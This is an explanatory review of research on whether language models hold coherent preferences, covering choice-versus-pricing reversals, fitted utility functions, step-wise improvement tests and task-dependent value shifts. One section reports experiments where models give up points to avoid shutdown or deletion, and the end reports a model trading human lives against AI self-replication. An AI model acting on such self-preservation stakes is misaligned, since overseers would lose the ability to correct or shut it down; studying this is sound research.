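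In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, and then choose between actions in 3,000 concrete dilemmas that set those values against each other. When the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", they gave one of these answers in at least 48% of the abstract comparisons, and at least one model did so every time.

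Letting models abstain on the abstract questions made their remaining answers more informative. Mahajan and colleagues ranked the 16 values by each model's abstract answers and again by its forced choices in the dilemmas, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 once the model could abstain on the abstract questions. Its forced choices matched its firmer abstract views too well to have been mere tie-breaking. When models could abstain in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. This is weak evidence that their values conflict, because so many answers were neutral that few choices were left for ranking the values.

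A neutral answer is also hard to interpret. "Depends" may mean that the model would need more facts to choose, or that its developers trained it to avoid taking sides. Models can underuse such answers too. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), no model picked "none of the above" when one of the options met the stated requirements. When no option met them, GPT-5.2 picked "none of the above" only 61% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 3%. A model that never answers "no preference" may have a firm ranking, or it may just tend to pick one of the options offered.

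Slightly improving one option can help test whether a model is indifferent between two options or has no ranking of them, without relying on self-report. If a model is exactly indifferent between protecting 10 hectares of forest and restoring a library, adding one hectare should make it prefer the forest. If it has no ranking of the two, the extra hectare may not produce a preference, and its choice could still depend on which option comes first.

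### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The classic human preference reversal depends on whether people choose between options or price them, not on the order of the options. *Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives an example from Tversky and Thaler with two bets. One offers an 8/9 chance of winning 4 and the other a 1/9 chance of winning 40, so their average payoffs are 3.56 and 4.44. People tend to choose the first bet but price the second higher.

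Preference reversals between choosing and bidding violate procedure invariance, the principle that two valid ways of measuring a preference should give the same ranking. Slovic and Lichtenstein demonstrated the effect in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971). In three experiments, people who had chosen the bet they were likelier to win (the P bet) often then bid more for the one with the larger prize (the $ bet), whether they were buying or selling. Slovic and Lichtenstein repeated the experiment in Las Vegas, and in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* they argue that the form of the answer changes how people process the information.

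Their explanation is that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it for the odds. Starting from 4 requires only a small adjustment, but starting from 40 requires a very large one, and people who stop adjusting too early set a price well above 4. People choosing between bets don't have to name an amount of money, so the prize influences them less.

### How much of the human effect is noise?

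Noise can explain why preferences reverse more often in one direction than in the other, even though random errors might be expected to produce equal numbers of each. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* that a stable preference can produce this imbalance when choices and prices are noisy to different degrees.

Someone who truly prefers the P bet might choose it 90% of the time and price it higher 60% of the time. If the errors are independent, they will choose the P bet but price the $ bet higher in 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of trials, and do the opposite in only 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%. This imbalance is the typical human pattern, but here it appears without any change of preference. The test for a stable preference in one person is therefore whether both rates fall on the same side of 50%, even if they differ.

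The test is weaker still for groups, because people differ in both their preferences and their errors. O'Donoghue and colleagues worked out which combinations of choices and valuations stable preferences could produce, then checked 323 older experiments and 424 newer ones. In roughly 70% to 80% of them, people chose the safer option more often than their valuations implied, as the traditional account predicts. But even under the strictest assumptions about noise, the results were statistically incompatible with stable preferences in only 20% of the older experiments and 12% of the newer ones.

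That doesn't clear people of inconsistency, because the test can miss real instability. The newer experiments recorded choices and valuations from the same people, which allows a sharper test. Assuming that preferences and errors follow normal distributions, O'Donoghue and colleagues rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. The deviations had no consistent direction, however. Choices were the more cautious measure in about half the groups and valuations in the other half. So noise can account for the usual evidence of reversals in most experiments, but probably not for everything people do when they switch between choosing and pricing. (A rejection could also mean that the normal distributions were a bad assumption.)

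*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) keeps a single set of preferences but makes the noise depend on how hard the options are to compare. In the model, comparisons are harder when options trade one feature against another, such as a long shot against a sure sum. When people price something that is hard to compare with money, their answers drift toward the middle of the range of prices on offer, which inflates the price of a long shot. The model implies that reversals should change with the unit people use to value a bet. In the experiments, people showed the classic reversals when they priced bets in money, but the reversals disappeared in the aggregate when people instead gave the probability of winning that would make another bet equally good.

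### The same test on language models

The LessWrong post *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* directly tests language models for the choosing-and-pricing reversal. It covers Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5, using 28 pairs of gambles, three prompt formats and 25,920 calls. In its opening example, a model chooses one of two sales leads for a business but, in a separate session, puts a higher selling price on the other. The models frequently chose the safer gamble but valued the riskier one more, as people do. Choices and valuations often disagreed even at each model's highest reasoning setting.

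That last result is surprising given how steady reasoning models are on simple lotteries. A model that calculates expected payoffs would choose the 1/9 chance of 40 and also price it higher, so it would never reverse on that pair. But the result fits a broader finding in *Behavioral Economics of AI* that models' answers to preference questions become more human-like as models grow larger or more advanced.

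O'Donoghue and colleagues' warning also applies here, since a model could reverse more often in the typical human direction than in the opposite one even if it had a single preference, with different amounts of noise when choosing and when pricing. But an experimenter can ask one model the same question many times, and so can run the stricter test for individuals. If a model chooses the P bet in most runs and prices the $ bet higher in most runs, unbiased noise can't explain the reversal. The post's design takes ten samples for each combination of model, setting and question, which is enough to detect a strong reversal of this kind but too few to settle close cases.

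### Can one set of dollar values fit a model's answers?

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested procedure invariance with ordinary purchases. Six models read a description of what a user wants in a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. They then estimated either the most the user would pay for an item or, given two items with listed prices, how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

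The answers should be arithmetically consistent. Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay at most $400 for a flight listed at $300, and at most $480 for one listed at $350. The user gains $100 from the first and $130 from the second, so the second flight's price could rise by $30 before the user stopped preferring it. If the model answers $60 when asked directly for that amount, its dollar values are inconsistent but its ranking is unchanged. If it answers that the second flight's price must fall by $20, its ranking has reversed.

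Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each, and checked whether any assignment of dollar values could reproduce the average answers. They split the questions into nine groups, one for each user description. For five models, no assignment fitted any group. For Qwen 3.6 27B, there were four groups that no assignment fitted. The best-fitting values missed by an average of 2% to 6% of the listed price for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels. Qwen's typical miss on hotels was the largest of any model, so its better result probably reflects noisier answers, which make inconsistency harder to prove.

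When the type of question changed, the models usually preferred the same option but often gave inconsistent answers about how much better it was. Ford and colleagues compared the two types of question across 48 pairs and found statistically clear disagreements in 42% to 88% of pairs, depending on the model, but clear reversals in only 2% to 12.5%. GPT-5.5 had 40 disagreements and one reversal.

The study also tested whether direct and indirect comparisons agreed when the type of question stayed the same. A model compared two offers directly, then compared each with a third, intermediate offer. The two steps should add up to the direct answer. The disagreements were generally smaller, and no model had more than four clear reversals in 96 comparisons. Changing the type of question therefore caused more inconsistency than adding a step. But Ford and colleagues used only one wording for each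 type, so some of the inconsistency could come from those wordings. They also assume that a dollar is worth the same to the user at any price, which may not be true for someone on a tight budget. And the models were estimating a user's preferences, so the results are only indirect evidence about any preferences of their own.

### Principles in the abstract and choices in a concrete case

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared the general principles a model endorses with the choices it makes in particular cases. They wrote 23 general questions, each with ten paraphrases, and followed them with concrete scenarios in which each option stood for one of two competing principles. They then measured the difference between how often a model favors a principle in the abstract and how often it follows that principle in the scenarios. A model that endorses a principle in nine paraphrases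 out of ten and follows it in half the scenarios scores 0.4. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.371 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.355. Gu and colleagues excluded Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the comparison because it stayed neutral on 84% of the general questions, even when told to pick a side.

Those averages overstate the inconsistency. The measure can't go below zero, so random variation raises the average. A model with no leaning that answered ten questions of each kind at random would still score about 0.18 on average.

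Some of the scenarios don't contradict the principle either. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and would have a self-driving car swerve into one person to spare five, but not into two. These views are consistent, because the principle only covers sacrificing one life.

In a cleaner case, only gender changed between prompts. The first prompt told GPT-4.1 that it was Peter, attractive and earning $80,000, and offered two possible partners, one better-looking and the other better-paid. The model picked the better-looking one. When the prompt made it Kate, with the same looks and income, and the partners were men, it picked the better-paid one. When asked to explain, the model cited compatibility and long-term stability but did not mention gender.

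Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own stated ranking of the 16 values into its instructions before the dilemmas. A few small models then followed their rankings more closely, but many models followed them less closely, including every Claude model tested. If a model had one set of values and merely overlooked them in concrete cases, this reminder should have helped.

### A different procedure or a different self?

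A different question format can prompt a different procedure for producing an answer without changing the values behind it. Examples of such procedures are "take the first one if they look equal" and "start from the prize and adjust". Similarly, someone who adds up a bill in their head and then on a calculator may get two different totals even though what they want hasn't changed.

Buchanan and Foster's training experiments support this reading of position bias. They trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B to be nearly neutral toward risk, and also trained the second against position effects. The share of first-listed choices fell from 57% in the first version to 50% in the second, while the measured attitude to risk was on target in both. If a separate self with its own attitude to risk had caused the first-listed choices, removing it should have shifted the model's measured attitude.

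The evidence is thinner for prices. If asking for a price brings out a risk-seeking self, the model's patience or generosity in the same conversation may change too. If the model is only starting from the prize amount and adjusting down, its patience and generosity should stay the same, and asking it to give values as probabilities instead of dollars should shrink the reversals, as it does in people. Ford and colleagues' prompts each ask for a single dollar amount, so they can't distinguish the two explanations. Peter and Kate look more like two selves because each has a recognizable set of tastes, but the prompt told the model to play them.

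## Can one utility function describe a model's choices?

The experiments above mostly used questions designed to expose contradictions in a model's choices. Across a wide range of ordinary comparisons, those choices might still follow one utility function fairly closely, with contradictions limited to close or awkward cases. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argued that large models have a utility function in roughly this sense, and that models' preferences become more coherent as the models become more capable. Studies from late 2025 and 2026 have since cast doubt on that claim.

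### Fitting utilities to thousands of choices

The study uses 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, global poverty falling by 10% and an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each prompt gives a model two of them, asks which state of the world it would prefer, and allows only "A" or "B". The model answers ten times with the outcomes in one order and ten times with them swapped, at temperature 1. If it picks the kayak in 14 of the 20 runs, that counts as a 70% preference for the kayak.

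Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about. The procedure therefore fits initial utilities to a random set of pairs. It then adds pairs of outcomes that have similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far, and fits again. It uses 8,965 pairs in all, according to the later conference version of Mazeika and colleagues' paper.

The utilities come from a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. In this model, the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next. It follows a bell curve with a mean μ and a spread σ, and every outcome has its own mean and its own spread. The chooser draws a value for each of the two outcomes on offer and picks the higher one. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

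P(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)]

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below *z*. It is 50% at 0, 69% at 0.5 and 84% at 1.

Suppose the kayak has a mean of 1.0 and a spread of 0.6, while a coffee mug has a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.8. The means differ by 0.5, and the combined spread is the square root of 0.36 + 0.64, which is 1. The model should therefore pick the kayak 69% of the time, or in about 14 of 20 runs. If both spreads were half as large, the combined spread would be 0.5 and the model should pick the kayak 84% of the time.

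Whatever the spreads are, *x* wins more than half the time exactly when it has the higher mean, so the means place all 500 outcomes in a single order. No set of means and spreads can reproduce a cycle of majority choices. The fit is a real test because 1,000 numbers (a mean and a spread for each outcome) must account for thousands of pairs, including random pairs left out of the fitting.

### The case for yes

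Noise alone can't explain how consistent the choices measured by Mazeika and colleagues were. GPT-4o's fitted utilities predicted its majority choice on 92.0% of the held-out pairs, while the same procedure gave 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. Cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, were also rare. Choosing between each pair by coin toss would produce a cycle among three options a quarter of the time, but the rate in the largest models was below 1%.

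The study covers 23 models, from very small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It measures scale by each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. These scores correlated at 0.76 with the accuracy of the fitted utilities. Higher-scoring models also gave more decisive answers.

The utilities also predicted some behavior outside the original comparisons. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100, with the other outcomes. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its possible results, as expected-utility theory requires. They also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time, although the list contained many others.

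### How robust are the fitted utilities?

To see whether the utilities depend on how the question is put, the same study refitted them for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini under many variations. It translated the prompts into six other languages, added typos, reworded the question, changed the labels from A and B to pairs such as Red and Blue, and placed the question after long software-engineering logs. The new utilities correlated strongly with the old ones every time. (Software logs are only one kind of task, and other deployment contexts could matter more.)

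However, two sets of utilities can be highly correlated and still contain many preference reversals. If both sets follow bell curves and their correlation is 0.95, they rank about 10% of all pairs in opposite orders. The outcomes range from kayaks to asteroid strikes, so the correlation mostly reflects large differences that rewording is unlikely to reverse. The reworded questions also kept the same descriptions of the outcomes. "Which option do you prefer?" became "Which of these choices would you select?", which is a much milder change than restating lives saved as deaths.

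Averaging over the two orders hides another kind of inconsistency. Mazeika and colleagues defend the averaging by arguing that models use position to express indifference. GPT-4o always chose $10,000 over a car and the car over $1,000, but when the amount was $3,000, it always answered "A", whichever option came first. Position determined the answer only when the options were close in value, which fits the tie-breaking that Buchanan and Foster found with investment portfolios.

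Three amounts are too few to establish indifference. If GPT-4o also answered "A" at $2,500 and at $5,000, a missing ranking or a bonus for the first option would be a likelier explanation than indifference. Averaging over both orders also made the fitted utilities more accurate across many models, which the study presents as strong evidence of indifference. But averaging would also improve the fit if the order effect were simply a bonus for the first option.

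### Improving one option step by step

Ajayi and colleagues tested whether preferences over a fixed list extend to improved and worsened versions of the same outcomes. They had Claude Opus 4.6 turn outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list into "ladders" of seven versions each, with the original in the middle. A ladder about a recession, for example, could run from very deep to very mild. Human reviewers flagged ladders for revision, and GPT-5.5 then audited 146 ladders. It compared the steps in pairs, argued for and against each step being a clear improvement, and ranked all seven from a shuffled list. One hundred ladders passed all three checks.

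The experiment then compared each step with the same 30 statements, 20 times per statement. This gives every model 3,000 curves, each showing how often each of the seven versions of one outcome beat one of those statements. If the outcome gets better at every step, its win rate should never fall. The main measure, strict monotonicity, is the percentage of curves that never fall. The table gives this percentage for the six models tested both with and without reasoning, and the percentage of curves with a statistically reliable trend across the steps.

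| Model | Never falls, reasoning off | Never falls, reasoning on | Reliable trend, reasoning off | Reliable trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
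| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning raised the first measure by 17 to 33 points in the GPT-5.4 family and by much less in Opus 4.6 and Nemotron, but lowered it in GLM-4.5 Hybrid. Model size had no consistent effect. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than GPT-5.4 Standard both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, scored 60.0%, slightly above GPT-5.4 Standard with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, may itself make preferences more coherent.

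This conflicts with the claim that coherence rises with scale, but the two studies measure different things. Mazeika and colleagues included models with as few as half a billion parameters, many of which could barely answer the questions consistently. Coherence could rise steeply among such models and then level off among larger ones.

### Why the strict measure is hard to read

A curve has six steps, and it fails if the win rate falls at any of them. If a model's win rate held or rose at 92% of steps and the falls were independent, the model would pass only 61% of its curves. The average pass rate across the study's 16 configurations was 59.5%, so a typical model's win rate may fall at only about one step in twelve.

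The strict measure also ignores how far the win rate falls, so a drop from 20 wins to 19 counts the same as a drop from 20 to none. A true cycle requires the model to prefer the rival to the improved outcome, which happens only if the win rate falls below half. Because the experiment ran at temperature 0, even a large drop may reflect a near-tie.

The measure is lenient in one respect, because a flat curve passes. A model that always picked the first option would give every step a win rate of exactly 50% and score 100%. A flat curve can also be sensible, since even the mildest recession may lose to a cure for a disease every time. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest score with reasoning on, but its average curves are notably flat, and it has the lowest share of reliable trends. Turning reasoning on also lowered that share in all six models. Some of the apparent gain from reasoning could therefore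 come from win rates that respond less to the improvements.

The softer measures are more favorable, and show that models clearly respond to the improvements, mostly in a predictable way. The best-fitting curve that moves in only one direction accounts for 93% of the variation in win rates on average, and 77% of curves have a reliable trend. Ajayi and colleagues also predicted held-out choices from the step number and the identity of the rival. The AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen win receives a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen loss, averaged 91.8%, compared with 66.4% when they shuffled the step numbers.

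Poorly made ladders can't explain all the remaining failures. GPT-5.4 Standard without reasoning picked the better of two steps 99.0% of the time when it compared them directly. Even if all its errors involved neighboring steps, it would have misjudged only 3.5% of neighboring pairs. Yet it passed only 41.3% of curves, which would require failures at about 14% of neighboring pairs if the failures are independent. So in many cases the model picks the better of two versions in a direct comparison but chooses it less often than the worse one against the same rival.

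Ajayi and colleagues argue that the failures aren't generic noise, because they cluster by topic. Without reasoning, models passed 68% of curves about life and species but only 38% about personal freedom and 40% about religion. They suggest that the models reproduce real disagreements in their training text. But there are only four ladders about life and species, three about personal freedom, and one about religion, so a couple of awkward ladders could produce the pattern. Noise could also make failure rates differ between topics, because it causes more failures where the steps are closer together in value.

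### Trading points against shutdown

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, November 2025) varied the penalty attached to an option instead of the option's quality. Eight models played a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. The prompt told the model to maximize its points, but added that choosing 3 would also bring a penalty, on a scale from 0 to 10. Five versions of the game each used a different penalty: reduced computing capacity, restricted capabilities, human oversight, shutdown or deletion. In a sixth version, choosing 2 brought free time as a reward. Each model answered 50 times at each level.

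A model that dislikes deletion should take the 3 points when the deletion penalty is low and give them up when it is high. The study counts a model as coherent on a topic if its choices change substantially and reliably as the penalty rises, without reversing. Only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and topic met this standard. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the extra point as soon as there was any deletion penalty, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so only from about the middle of the scale. The study found no detectable trade-off in 26 combinations.

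The figure of 5 in 48 makes the models look less coherent than they were. A model that always takes 3 points because the instructions say to maximize points, and gives no weight to shutdown, is consistent. Opus 4.1's responses also fit one utility function, in which deletion outweighs a point and nothing else on the list does. Sonnet 4.5 went from always choosing 3 to never choosing it as its capabilities became more restricted, but the study classed this as a weak trade-off because, as with the ladders, a small irregularity was enough to fail the test. The better evidence against a stable utility function is that 22 of the 48 combinations showed irregular patterns, including several with large changes in choice.

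### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

In people, a preference usually affects effort as well as choices. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the same is true of seven language models. They first fitted Thurstonian utilities to each model's choices among outcomes in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and political policies. The utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%, an even better fit than the earlier one for GPT-4o.

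Each model then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described the task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged the two pieces without knowing which was which.

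The piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Larger gaps in utility made no difference, and neither did letting the models reason before writing the essays. The models did no better work when the prize was saving 1,000 lives than when the competition had no stated prize.

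The models could produce better work that the judges recognized. Pieces written with a strong appeal for effort in the prompt won 76.8% of the time, with a reliable gain in 25 of the 28 combinations. Pieces written when the prompt called the model "world-class" beat those written when it said "skilled" 61.2% of the time. When the prize would benefit a harmful cause, the model's piece won only 40.5% of the time against one written with no stated cause. So a consequence in the prompt can affect the quality of the work, though training to avoid helping with harm may explain that result better than a general concern for outcomes.

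Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are no evidence that a model's preferences act as incentives. This is a serious problem for the idea that a fitted utility function captures goals a model pursues whenever it can, but a smaller one for the idea that the function describes the model's choices. A conscientious translator might rank charities consistently and still translate equally well for all of them, and a model may likewise treat an imaginary sponsor as irrelevant to the task. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Preferences may matter most where the task itself is to recommend or decide.

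### Why a good fit doesn't imply one evaluator

Utility functions fitted to these models' choices are more informative than some philosophical arguments suggest, because the method failed on random answers and succeeded on choices left out of the fit. Philosophers have argued that utility representations reveal little, since it is easy to find a function that fits a fixed set of choices after the fact. But the held-out pairs come from the same list, with the same prompt and usually no surrounding task. A good fit on them shows that the model ranks those outcomes consistently under those conditions, but not that one set of preferences produced the ranking.

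For example, suppose a model contains two selves, each with its own complete ordering of the 500 outcomes. The first self answers 70% of the time and the second 30%, and they disagree about a third of the pairs. The model always gives the same answer on pairs where they agree, and follows the first self 70% of the time on the rest. The first self's utility function therefore predicts the majority choice on essentially every pair, even though the second self gives 30% of the answers. The model's average confidence, meaning the share of answers that go to the more popular option, would be about 90%, close to GPT-4o's 90.3%.

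The reported accuracy and confidence can't rule out that GPT-4o has two selves, though that doesn't make it likely. In a Thurstonian fit, disagreement between selves would look like noise, with larger spreads for the outcomes they disagree about. Distinguishing disagreement from noise requires looking at the pattern of the choice probabilities as well as the majority choices.

The same network's choices can also fit very different utility functions when the prompt changes. Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as various American politicians and fitted a utility function to each one's choices. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. The usual prompt names no character, so the utilities measured with it may belong to the default assistant persona rather than to the network as a whole.

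Conclusions that depend on the size of the gaps between utilities are more fragile still. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of saving *N* lives in each country,

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*

and used the curves to work out how many lives in one country GPT-4o would trade for one in another. They report that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the model may deny any such preference when asked outright. Because the curve is logarithmic, small changes in utility have large effects on these rates. If *a* is 0.5 for both countries, a gap of 1.15 in *b* gives a rate of 10 to 1. Moving the gap by 0.35 in either direction changes the rate to 5 or 20. Ford and colleagues found that models can keep the same ranking of options while contradicting themselves about how much better one option is, which is exactly the kind of error that would distort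 these rates.

### The best reply for the utility view

A defender of the utility view can accept nearly all of this. Economists use utility functions to describe people, who also have cyclic preferences, respond to wording and make mistakes. Nobody expects the description to be exact, but it is useful if a short list of numbers predicts most choices, and here it predicts more than nine in ten. The fitted utilities also extend, imperfectly, to lotteries and open-ended questions. The softer measures in the ladder study add support by showing that models usually respond predictably to versions of outcomes that weren't on the original list.

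The defender of a single utility function can add that any rival account has to predict choices better. Saying that the model has several selves explains nothing if it only renames the choices that the utility function gets wrong. To improve on one utility function with noise, the account has to predict which choices will change, in what circumstances, and which other choices will change with them. One utility function is the better description if its errors are random, but if they vary with the prompt's wording or the model's task, treating them as noise discards information about what the model will choose.

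## Do a model's values change with the task it is doing?

The utilities Mazeika and colleagues measured stayed stable when they reworded the questions or added unrelated software logs, but in every version the model was only answering a question. Outside experiments, a model usually makes choices as part of a larger task, known as its deployment context. A model drafting a travel article has to decide which country to feature, and one planning a charity's budget has to weigh one group's needs against another's. If a model's values change with the task, utilities measured with bare questions may not predict its choices during such tasks.

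### Values that shift with irrelevant text

In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) argued that it is a mistake to treat a language model as an individual with its own values. They compared a model to a particle in quantum mechanics, which can be in several states at once until a measurement leaves it in one. Similarly, they suggested, a model can express many sets of values, and each prompt selects one. They called these sets of values "perspectives", a broader term than "persona" because even a configuration file or a program written by thousands of people has a perspective in this sense.

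Kovač and colleagues gave an early version of ChatGPT psychology questionnaires covering ten personal values, such as benevolence and achievement, and six cultural ones, such as individualism. Irrelevant text preceded each question, such as a short chat about chess or the opening paragraph of Wikipedia's article on jazz. In another version, the questions were formatted as Python or C++ code. The chats and the formats significantly shifted all 16 scores, and the music paragraphs shifted 13. For example, ChatGPT scored lower on benevolence when the questions were formatted as C++ than when they were formatted as chat. The researchers report that such shifts were often larger than the changes in people's values over eight years of early adulthood.

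They repeated each questionnaire 50 times with the possible answers in different orders, so the model's preference for answers in certain positions can't explain the differences. But they used only one paragraph for each kind of music, so an apparent effect of jazz, for example, may come from that particular paragraph. To show that a type of context matters, an experimenter has to reword the context and get the same shift.

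### Ranking countries in five tasks

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) ran this check in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* as part of a much larger experiment, in which five models made over 1.2 million choices: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The neutral prompt contained only a question. The other four prompts told the model that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog (video diary) script, and asked it to choose an option as part of that task. The model could write up to 768 tokens before giving its choice on the last line.

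In the first experiment, models compared 15 countries in pairs. Four questions were matters of taste: which country has better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people or a more interesting culture. The other two, about democracy and life expectancy, were largely factual. Each model answered every question about every pair 20 times in each order. The main test excluded trials in which the answer changed with the order, roughly a fifth of the total.

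The five tasks form ten pairs, which makes 300 comparisons across six questions and five models. The choices differed significantly in 37% of them, compared with about 5% expected by chance. A second test compared each country's rank on each question across the tasks. The rank differed significantly between at least two tasks in 76.7% of country-question combinations, including 89.3% of those for matters of taste and 51.3% of those for factual questions.

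Of 60 differences between tasks, 33 were significant for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most of any model, and 15 were significant for Llama 3.1 8B, the fewest. Outside the Reddit task, Claude also gave the same answer in both orders more often than any other model. Steadier answers make a shift of a given size easier to detect, so stronger models don't necessarily have more changeable preferences.

The shifts also had a common direction. Trhlik and colleagues sorted the countries into seven from the Global North, such as France and Japan, and eight from the Global South, such as Brazil and Kenya. All five models moved toward the South when they wrote a vlog and toward the North when the prompt was neutral, relative to their own averages. If each task pushed each model in a random direction, all five would agree on a given task only one time in 16. (The models probably learned from much of the same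 text, so they aren't five independent witnesses.)

This changes how to interpret an earlier audit by Kerche and colleagues, who concluded from 20 million choices by GPT-4o-mini that the model systematically favors the Global North. They asked their questions outside of any task. In the newer experiment, models prompted this way answered toward the Northern end of their range, and on matters of taste, Mistral, Qwen and Claude leaned toward the South overall.

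### Changing the task or just the wording

Trhlik and colleagues repeated the country experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with each instruction reworded to see how much of this was noise. For example, the model was "composing" a Reddit post instead of "writing" one. The table gives the North-South gap on matters of taste, which is the average rank of the Southern countries minus the average rank of the Northern ones. A gap of 0 means no favoritism, and a gap of 7.5 means that every Northern country ranks above every Southern one.

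| Task | Gap, original wording | Gap, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 2.68 | 2.41 |
| News article | 2.61 | 2.75 |
| Reddit post | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| School essay | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Vlog script | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Rewording changed the gap by at most a third of a position. Switching from the neutral question to the vlog changed it by 2.0 positions with the original wording and 1.4 with the new wording. The other four tasks had similar gaps, so only the vlog clearly differs on this measure.

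The individual choices show the same pattern. Rewording changed them significantly in 3 of 30 comparisons, and changing the task did so in 22 of 60. Changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150, about what chance would produce. For matters of taste, the rankings under the two wordings correlated at 0.98 on average, while rankings from different tasks correlated at 0.92.

Random sampling therefore can't explain the shifts, and an accident of wording probably doesn't explain the vlog effect in this model. However, the check used only one rewording of each instruction, mostly with close synonyms, and left out the other four models.

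### What happens to exchange rates

The second experiment used 50 outcomes, most of them similar to those on Mazeika and colleagues' list. They included one death prevented in Europe, a debt of $10,000, 100 bees saved, an AI system gaining unmonitored internet access, and nuclear war. Trhlik and colleagues fitted Thurstonian utilities separately for each task.

The overall ranking of outcomes changed little between tasks. Rankings from different tasks correlated at 0.96 on average, and nuclear war and mass extinction stayed near the bottom. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. Outcomes about animals shifted most often, in 34% of comparisons, and world events least often, in 7%. The paper emphasizes how unstable the rankings of human lives and self-preservation are, because those matter most for safety, but self-preservation (22%) shifted barely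 more often than money (20%). Some of the shifts were also between outcomes with nearly equal utilities. For example, the list includes one death averted in each of seven regions, and a slight change in utilities is enough to reorder those.

The exchange rate between two outcomes depends on the size of their utilities as well as their order. Suppose "no change" has a utility of 0 and, with a neutral prompt, averting a death has a utility of 3 and receiving $1 million has a utility of 1.5. The exchange rate is 3 / 1.5 = 2. If the utilities in a Reddit post are 3 and 1, the rate is 3. The model still ranks averting a death above the money, but the exchange rate is 1.5 times as large.

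Trhlik and colleagues calculated this rate for every pair of outcomes in all five tasks, then divided each pair's largest rate by its smallest. For the median pair, this ratio averaged 2.47 across the models, ranging from 1.69 in Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 in Claude.

The factor looks large because it compares the extremes of five tasks. The typical change between two tasks was a factor of 1.55. Both figures are about what one would expect if each utility varied at random by a little under 30% from task to task. The wording and temperature checks covered only the country rankings, so there is no comparable figure for how much exchange rates change when only the wording changes.

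The rates also depend on how the model ranks "no change". If the utility of "no change" falls by 1 relative to everything else, the utilities in the neutral example, which are measured from "no change", rise from 3 and 1.5 to 4 and 2.5. The exchange rate then falls from 2 to 1.6, although the model chooses between the life and the money as before. Something like this may have happened in Mistral, which ranked the status quo much lower when it wrote for Reddit.

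These rates are not amounts of money either. For the typical outcome about human life, the rate between a life and a large sum varied by a factor of 1.89. The paper concludes that the monetary value of a life can nearly double, but that would follow only if a second million dollars were worth as much to the model as the first.

For six of the seven regions, Claude ranked averting one death there below preventing an AI system from replicating and modifying itself when the task was a school essay. It did so for two regions when the task was a vlog, and for none in the other three tasks. This change, one of the most striking, doesn't depend on exchange rates.

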